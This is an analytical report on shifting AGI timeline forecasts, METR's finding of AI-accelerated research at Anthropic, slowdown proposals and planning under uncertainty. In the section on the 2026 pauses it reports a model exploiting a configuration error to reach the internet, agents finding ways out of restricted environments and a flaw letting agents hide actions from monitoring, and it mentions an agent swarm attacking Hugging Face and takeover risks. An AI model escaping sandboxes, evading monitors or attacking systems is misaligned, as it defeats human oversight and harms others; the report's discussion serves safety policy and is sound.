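The AI Futures Project has published enough of its reasoning to show what the feedback loop does to a date. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It had moved to 2028 by February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out. He had been persuaded mainly by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument that AI would still have gaps to close after it had mastered the benchmarks. These are the project's later medians, from its published updates:

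| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Two models of when AI will replace the best programmers |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland corrected the model and lowered his estimate of how much AI helped; Kokotajlo discussed the evidence with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
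| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little further change |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, from late 2029 | Earlier by a similar amount | Faster growth in time horizons; a lower requirement for automating coding |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | New methods based on coding speedups and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

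The rows for different milestones aren't directly comparable. An automated coder would probably arrive before AGI, so the 2028 date in the April 2026 row is a smaller change from the previous row than it looks.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The forecasters also adjusted the new model's output by judgment. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland moved the date for the automated coder a year and a half later but the date for AGI a year and a half earlier. He thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after coding was automated, because it left out AI's effects on hardware research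 and the wider economy.

The April 2026 change came more from trends. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added newly tested models and adopted METR's revised time horizons. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which would shorten ten doublings by 15 months. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at the new rate. This second change was a judgment, since nobody had measured how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

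By August the forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons because, as Lifland and colleagues explained, it isn't clear which horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. Doubling the gain repeatedly raises the speedup to 2, 3 and then 5 times, and the forecaster continues until the speedup reaches the level expected of an automated coder. The new method made the project's dates only slightly earlier.

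Then METR's assessment replaced an assumption about early speedups with an estimate from inside a company. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the *AI 2027* scenario had placed a speedup of 1.7 times from AI five months later. They published the November update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, the forecasters had expected trends to slow, if anything, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that occurred.

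Other measurements still lag behind the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo revised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening during 2027. Progress can be behind the scenario on those measures and ahead of it on AI's contribution to research. If METR's estimate of that contribution is right and the loop is strong, AI research could soon speed up enough to make up the lost time. The main reason for moving the SAR to 2027 disappears if METR's estimate is too high.

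### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

In the most alarmed readings of METR's report, AI progress keeps accelerating. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Mowshowitz thinks everyone should take the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, but that some people have gone too far by treating it as the baseline. He points out that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

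Naam disputes the measurements behind such extrapolations. He argues that actual research is much messier than benchmark tasks. If he is right, AI's ability to do research may be growing much more slowly than its benchmark scores. In the equation, R would then rise by less than A, and the loop would be weaker than it appears. METR's finding doesn't refute his argument, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

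Naam's evidence is also inconclusive. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google, with little if any from Anthropic because it hasn't published anything as detailed. He and METR are therefore studying different companies as well as different kinds of work. A company could also speed up considerably by automating tidy tasks and leaving the messy ones to people, though the messy tasks would then become the bottleneck.

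A reader who uses AI every day at work told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agrees that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and gives the example of a model that can solve Millennium Prize Problems but can't edit his videos. He still thinks that AI that is unusually good at machine-learning research, even if it isn't good at most other jobs, could make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that this would produce models with the broad abilities current ones lack.

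How much AI can speed up AI research depends on whether it can tell when its research has succeeded. Patel thinks it often can, because AI research has many measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Cindy Wu objects that defining a measure that a model can't satisfy by cheating is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that improvements found on narrow tests have often worked more generally. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and the same design later worked for writing text and generating images.

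Wu also argued that someone has to create the data and training tasks that a measure depends on. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering it and generating synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in other fields. This answers Wu's argument well for pre-training, but less well for skills that models learn by practising on tasks, where someone first has to decide what counts as doing well. In METR's November study, the models failed to design useful tests of AI, which supports Wu's argument.

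METR's assessment also doesn't refute Erdil's doubt about rapid progress on fixed hardware. Growth in Anthropic's training compute didn't accelerate, but the company was still using more computing power than before. METR therefore observed better research tools and more hardware together, so its result can't show how much progress AI would have made if the chip supply had stopped growing.

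## Supply limits and political decisions that forecasts hold fixed

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" (Lifland and colleagues). This is a conditional forecast, meaning it applies only if its stated assumption holds. An unconditional forecast also accounts for the chance that the assumption fails. Conditional forecasts let forecasters avoid predicting what presidents and chief executives will decide, but people making plans need the unconditional date.

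### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

Suppose, purely as an example, that AI has a 50% chance of reaching some threshold by 2028 if nobody slows it down and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is a weighted average:

(0.7 × 50%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 38%

Another forecaster who disagreed only about politics might accept the 50% and the 10% but put the chance of a slowdown at 60%, which gives 26%.

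The overall figure can be lower still, because people are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. Without a slowdown, AI would reach the threshold by 2028 in 90% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, which still averages 50%. Now suppose half of the fast cases provoke a slowdown, but only a tenth of the slow ones do. The chance of a slowdown is still 30%, and the chance of AI reaching the threshold despite one is still 10%. But the overall chance falls from 38% to 30%, because the slowdowns mostly affect cases in which AI would otherwise have arrived early.

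Several of the most alarming recent forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development. In a podcast that Zvi Mowshowitz summarises, Paul Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow". He puts the risk that people lose control of AI within a year closer to 10% than to 1% overall, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, also assuming that nobody acts to slow AI down.

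Toby Ord, by contrast, told Wiblin (2026) that 2038 was simply his "50% confidence number" for transformative AI. The chance of a slowdown may therefore explain part of the gap between his date and the AI Futures Project's, in addition to their different thresholds and views of the technology.

### Chips, electricity and money

AI development could also slow down without anyone deciding to slow it. Developers need processors, memory chips, electricity and money at the same time, and a shortage of one can leave the others idle. Only a few companies make the most important chipmaking equipment, so the supply of processors can't grow as fast as budgets can.

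Budgets have limits too. Anthropic's stock market debut in November raised $81 billion, the largest such offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investment has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a budget of $81 billion would pass $500 billion in two years, roughly the announced size of Stargate, the American data-centre project. After four years it would be about $3.2 trillion, close to the size of the French economy. Investors might pay that, but they would need to see enormous revenue from AI first.

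Some forecasters therefore expect slower growth. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress, leaving aside any speedup from AI itself. They thought this would push milestones past the dates they got by extrapolating the pace of 2025. Ord, in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his writing on AI and compute, expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

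The best evidence against an early slowdown is METR's tentative finding, reported by ETV Bharat, that no significant bottleneck seemed likely to hold Anthropic back within 12 months. That period ends in about November 2027, so the finding does not rule out a shortage in 2028 or 2029.

A shortage at that point would delay distant thresholds much more than near ones. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2028, and that investment then stops growing while hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent rates. Effective compute would then grow about 4.5-fold a year. AI would already have passed a threshold one order of magnitude beyond today's level, so the shortage wouldn't affect that date. A threshold five orders of magnitude away would arrive in mid-2033 instead of at the end of 2031. The real delay would probably be longer, since researchers need computing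 power for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

A one-time loss of computing power matters much less than slower growth in it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so a company that gave up a large share of its chips would lose less ground than one might expect. If companies' computing power grows fourfold a year, for example, losing half of it sets a company back six months.

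### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

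In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

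Anthropic's delay is longer but covers less. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Smaller-scale research continues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The reassignments may matter more than the delay, since those people would otherwise have been making the models more capable.

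Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It still accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

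### How much time pacing would buy

In September, Amodei (2026) argued for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing, he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and he says explicitly that this doesn't mean halting training. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make AI safer. He thought earlier proposals to pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

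His second essay proposes a legally required waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with exemptions for safety and security work.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how far such measures would move the AI Futures Project's milestones. These are his median results:

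| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Pretraining is one stage of development, and Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods while they wait to start it. A waiting period has a larger effect because it keeps the newest model out of the research. The delay is longer for the later milestone, presumably because AI will be doing more of the research by then and the waiting period will apply to every new model.

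Even the longest of these delays is less than half the shorter time Amodei hoped to gain. The table's estimates are also generous, because for the 60 to 90 days Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The 14-day figures are based on developers keeping the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. If only Anthropic keeps it, a rival could still reach the milestone first, and the date of the first such system anywhere might hardly change.

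Lifland would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal, which was to set flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits could postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI) for years without delaying AGI, so forecasts of the two would need different adjustments.

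### Washington and Beijing

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. It has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to the outside evaluators that Amodei wants. None of these steps limits how fast a company may improve its models. At the end of November, Amodei still described his proposal as an early outline of possible legislation.

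Chinese reactions were hostile. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. ChinaTalk thinks China would be less likely to carry on and take the lead than many Americans fear. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released new models later, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy and would slow down too.

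This supports a modest slowdown by the United States alone, but not one lasting many years. If American companies stopped completely, their Chinese competitors would have only six or seven months of progress to make up, though catching up might take them longer than that.

An agreement between the two countries could last much longer. Ord thinks one is plausible if increasingly capable systems make the danger visible. He also thinks people are too quick to dismiss verification as unworkable. During the Cold War, he says, the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they had given up bombers by sawing them in half where spy planes could see them. Governments might similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips.

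He prefers a moratorium to a pause, because development resumes automatically after a pause, while a moratorium lasts until society decides to lift it. A moratorium might discourage speculative investment and become easier to maintain over time. It might also let chips accumulate while companies wait just below the limit, ready to race when it ends. In that case, it would delay superintelligence by less time than the moratorium lasted.

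### Forecasts that change the date

A forecast of AGI can influence the people who build it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises of AGI help attract the money spent pursuing it. Ordinary hype usually concerns a product that people can soon try, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check that promise now, so investors can go on believing it for years. Company leaders describe AGI as close enough to justify fast investment and light regulation, but far enough away that they don't have to deliver it yet.

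OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in 2025 with AGI research as an explicit aim. Belsunces Gonçalves's theoretical analysis of leaders' statements and documents can show that bold predictions and large investments occur together, but not that either causes the other. By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also had large revenues, which gave investors a reason to invest that didn't depend on any date for AGI.

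Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that deep hype makes regulation look obsolete. Amodei, however, is asking for a law that would let the government block his own company's models. A cynic could answer that warnings advertise how powerful a product is, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to his essay. If promises and warnings both count as hype, hardly anything a company leader says could be evidence against the theory.

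Forecasts could also speed up a race to superhuman AI by making it seem more urgent to get there first. Measurements of progress carry a similar risk, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's report.

There is clearer evidence that expecting fast progress leads people to call for restraint. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Their stated reason was that companies might be close to automating AI research. Amodei gave the expected acceleration from this automation as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The other was an event that had already happened, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, so forecasts were not the only cause.

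They deserve less credit for the delays. OpenAI paused in September because of a security failure. Anthropic disclosed its postponement ten days before METR published its findings, so the publication can't have prompted the delay, though the company already knew how fast it was moving.

Restraint would also make forecasts harder to score. If governments imposed a long pause in 2027 and no SAR appeared, the AI Futures Project's forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met. The measures Anthropic had adopted by December 2026 are too small to have that effect, since Lifland estimates they would delay the milestones by a few weeks at most. If 2027 ends without a SAR and nobody has done much more to slow AI down, the forecast will have been wrong.

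## Planning without knowing the date

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord advises people to stop arguing about whether transformative AI will come early or late, and to plan for both. He thinks everyone's forecast should be roughly as wide as his own, mainly because informed people still disagree so much. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to be almost certain that equally well-informed people outside it are wrong, although in a dispute between equals the other side is right about half the time. Many experts also give wide ranges. Among the leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

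Ord's argument assumes that the experts are about equally well informed. If a few have much better evidence, the others' disagreement is a weaker reason for doubt. The assumption was fair when Ord wrote the essay in early 2026, but METR's researchers have since spent 11 weeks with data that hardly anyone outside Anthropic has seen.

A wide range of possible dates can also become an excuse for not preparing. Ord expects many government ministers to hear that experts can't rule out a late date and to plan as if it were certain. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because it might not erupt. Other people will want to wait for better evidence, which works for some problems, but Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI probably won't go away until the changes have begun, when governments will have time only for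 crude emergency measures.

### Hedging towards early dates

Ord recommends hedging, which means putting more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. Suppose an hour of work does three times as much good if transformative AI is coming soon than if it is coming later. A 25% chance of early arrival then deserves as much attention as a 75% chance of later arrival.

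Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more than they do. He thinks professionals who work on making AI go well already hedge strongly, and he worries that they may have started to bet on an early date.

Such a bet could leave them with plans for the wrong world. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the leading companies and main technologies will be similar to today's. By 2035 there will have been two more presidential elections. A collapse in investment may have ruined today's leading AI companies, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. AI may have caused double-digit unemployment, which would change what voters want from regulation. Ord therefore advises against giving up principles to win over whoever runs companies and governments now. He also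 warns against statements that would discredit people worried about AI if nothing dramatic has happened by then.

Some projects make sense only at one end of the range of possible dates. Ord told Wiblin that there is no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but that doing so could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away.

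### What slow projects are worth

Many valuable projects, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation, take years to produce results. When Ord and Allan Dafoe met about ten years ago, Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

Ord had once decided against writing another book because he thought there wasn't enough time. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book would be worthless in that case and keep its full value otherwise, its expected value is:

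(0.8 × full value) + (0.2 × 0) = 80% of full value

The book is therefore still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project with immediate benefits.

This result depends heavily on the forecast. Under Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution, a book started then that took five years to write would have kept only about half its value. Ord's calculation also suits a book better than a movement. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities. The organisation took 17 years to grow to more than 10,000 members. A similar one founded today and growing at the same rate would reach that size in 2043, five years after Ord's median date, so transformative AI would probably interrupt its growth.

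Ord adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so each extra person can do more good now. This favours quick work, and he thinks it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. For example, if neglect doubles the value of direct work today, the book has to do 2.5 times as much good as that work would without the doubling, rather than 1.25 times.

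Even so, slow projects often remain worthwhile, because a person's best option can be several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He accepts that work aimed at early dates is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejects blanket advice to do only projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather people specialised, some preparing for next year and others for the 2040s. A person can reasonably choose either, as long as not everyone makes the same choice.

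### The case for concentrating on near dates

In November 2026 several researchers argued that there might be very little time left. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow work on the most advanced AI. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a SAR, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. If a company then used a misaligned SAR to design its successors, people would find it extremely hard to correct the problem. They also think that China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the finished model. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

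Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion, with more emphasis on security. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, leaving American companies unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Christiano also thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

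In his Hinton Lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano says society should probably slow AI development now, until it has the security and governance to slow it sharply later. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a material risk within 6 to 18 months. Part of his evidence comes from mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more advances in October than people had made in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if AI sped up machine learning research in the same way. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it.

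If these forecasts are right, most slow projects will finish too late. The AI Futures Project gives odds of 35% to 65% that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Those odds would reduce the value of Ord's book by the same percentage by its second year. A successful pause would restore much of that value by giving the book time to have an effect. People who want to work on slow projects therefore have their own reason to want others to work on a pause.

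Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. He hasn't seen any plan that would probably make superintelligence go well if someone built it in 2027.

### How far the new evidence should narrow the range

Ord's essay came out months before METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In July he still gave 2038 as his median. He thought self-improving AI probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, although he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

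Bayes' rule determines how much METR's finding should change such a forecast. Ord's distribution puts 10% on the first three years, or odds of 1 to 9. The rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if transformative AI is at most three years away than if it is further off. With a ratio of 5, the odds become 5 to 9, or 36%. The table applies several ratios to Ord's forecast, keeps the relative chances of all later years the same, and assumes that his probability rises evenly between 2031 and 2038.

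| Likelihood ratio | Chance by early 2029 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the finding is irrelevant) | 10% | 2038 |
| 2 | 18% | About 2037 |
| 5 | 36% | About 2033 |
| 10 | 53% | By early 2029 |

Ajeya Cotra's reading of METR's report would support a high ratio. She calls the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that to double a company's overall progress, its researchers' work must much more than double in speed. Growth in computing power accounts for part of the progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. She raises the figure to perhaps ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.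 But because progress requires ever more labour, AI's help must also keep growing to maintain the same pace.

There are good reasons to choose a lower ratio. METR studied one company, used well-specified tasks, and found much of the evidence hard to interpret. Naam's data on real research suggest much slower gains. Cotra took no part in METR's project and didn't see the unredacted report.

The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts use several methods and date a SAR between February 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date comes from the project's own model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate. The latest comes from extrapolating the growth in the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report from using AI. The methods aren't independent, because they rely heavily on evidence from the same company. Another reason for caution is that the forecasters' views can change quickly. In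 August, Lifland and colleagues felt "somewhat more confident" in their dates, but less than three months later, Lifland's median for a SAR had moved earlier by about three years.

A ratio between 2 and 5 seems reasonable on this evidence, but that is a judgment, and someone who trusts METR's unpublished evidence more could defend 10. Even at 10, 47% of the probability would fall after early 2029, some of it decades later. The new evidence is therefore a strong reason to move people and money towards preparing for near dates, but not to give up every project that needs five years.

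### Commitments triggered by ability

A company can avoid choosing a date by promising to act when its models reach a stated level of ability. The promise then applies whether that happens in 2027 or 2040. Anthropic makes such promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the dangers of its models. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches this threshold when two conditions hold:

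- The company observes or expects its models' overall abilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

By then, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

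Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in a private version it let METR read. Its central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

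In a review published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had therefore publicly denied reaching a threshold that its models may have crossed, and the public didn't learn this for almost four months. If the company was making two years of progress in one, that delay covered nearly eight months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic also wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

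More honesty wouldn't have settled the matter, because a threshold of 2 is well within the margin of error of METR's main estimate, 1.9. The wording is also open to argument. The estimate is practically 2 if all of the acceleration counts once AI is its main cause, but clearly lower if only AI's share counts, which Lifland and colleagues put at 1.7. METR also expects measurement to become more difficult. Kinniment and colleagues state in the full title of their November study that research-related abilities "are getting harder to measure".

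A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold also has a reason to decide that it hasn't, because crossing it brings burdensome duties. Outside review helps; for example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but Mother Jones points out that such access still depends on company policy.

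### Sorting plans by what they depend on

In a 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments against trip wires that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people argue about its importance when AI reaches it. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

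Some researchers recommend choosing triggers for reassessing plans. A government might review any plan that assumes a late date once AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about one work week, one doubling short of two weeks. But that horizon is for a 50% success rate, so a government should decide in advance how reliable the AI has to be.

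The evidence that should prompt action differs from one policy to another:

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, and on the assumption of an early date | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
| AI research, infrastructure and the training of specialists | Continuously | These investments take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
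| Education and help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Governments can measure these effects and adjust their response |

Governments need to start early even on help for workers, because better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up. A government that begins only after mass layoffs will leave people unprotected.

Sarma and colleagues also separate policies that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives, or nearly so, from those that make sense only for some dates. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI models are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules that take effect immediately make sense if the date is early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is late. The researchers ask officials to state their assumptions about the date openly, so that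 they know which policies to revisit when the evidence changes.

Many people argue that preparing too early is a much smaller mistake than preparing too late. Sarma and colleagues partly agree, but point out that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules could burden small companies more than large ones and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions people never attempted. The researchers prefer to start with measures that would be useful in many scenarios, as military planners do when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

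They also want forecasters to estimate how different decisions would change the date, because an official can't decide what to do from a probability alone. Lifland, for example, has estimated how much delay a compulsory waiting period would cause.

This preparation takes time, and Sarma and colleagues admit that much of what they recommend won't be ready if the earliest credible forecasts are right. They advise starting immediately and prioritizing whatever governments can finish quickly.

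## The argument for studying what follows instead of when

Researchers can also set the uncertain date aside and ask what would happen once machines surpass people, and which decisions people would have to make beforehand, without saying whether that is two years away or fifty. Three well-known works do this, each for a different reason.

### Three works that set the date aside

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's intelligence explosion into a formal argument. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+.

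Chalmers writes that the precise values for these periods are "not too important". He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Good and Vinge had expected greater-than-human intelligence within a few decades of when they wrote. Allowing centuries made Chalmers's conclusion much harder to dispute, and he thought that timescale was still near enough to be interesting. His own forecast was late by today's standards. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

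Chalmers also allows for "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. His conclusion is therefore conditional, like the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but he doesn't give a year.

Nick Bostrom (2014) was more explicit about timing in *Superintelligence*. He wrote in the preface that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being imminent or on anyone being able to predict precisely when one would happen. He thought superintelligence somewhat likely to arrive this century, but most of the book "is about what happens after". He and Müller had recently polled researchers and received answers that were centuries apart, so he knew how little he could learn from predicted dates. He was more interested in the aftermath because he thought people would probably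 get only one chance, since an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its goals.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind study how AI might progress beyond AGI "independent of when humanity hits this milestone". They set the date aside because, when growth is exponential or hyperbolic, small errors in the estimated growth rate soon lead to enormous errors in the forecast, so a mean or median forecast "may not be very informative for decision-making". They still want forecasting to become a large and continuous research effort, and they say that ASI within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed".

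### The argument in four premises

None of these works sets out the complete case for studying the aftermath instead of the date, but it can be reconstructed from them in four premises:

1. Nobody can know the date precisely enough to settle most choices about how to prepare.
2. How good or bad the result is depends more on what happens after the threshold than on the year.
3. Researchers can work out some of what happens afterwards without knowing the year.
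4. They have to do this work beforehand, and too few people are doing it.

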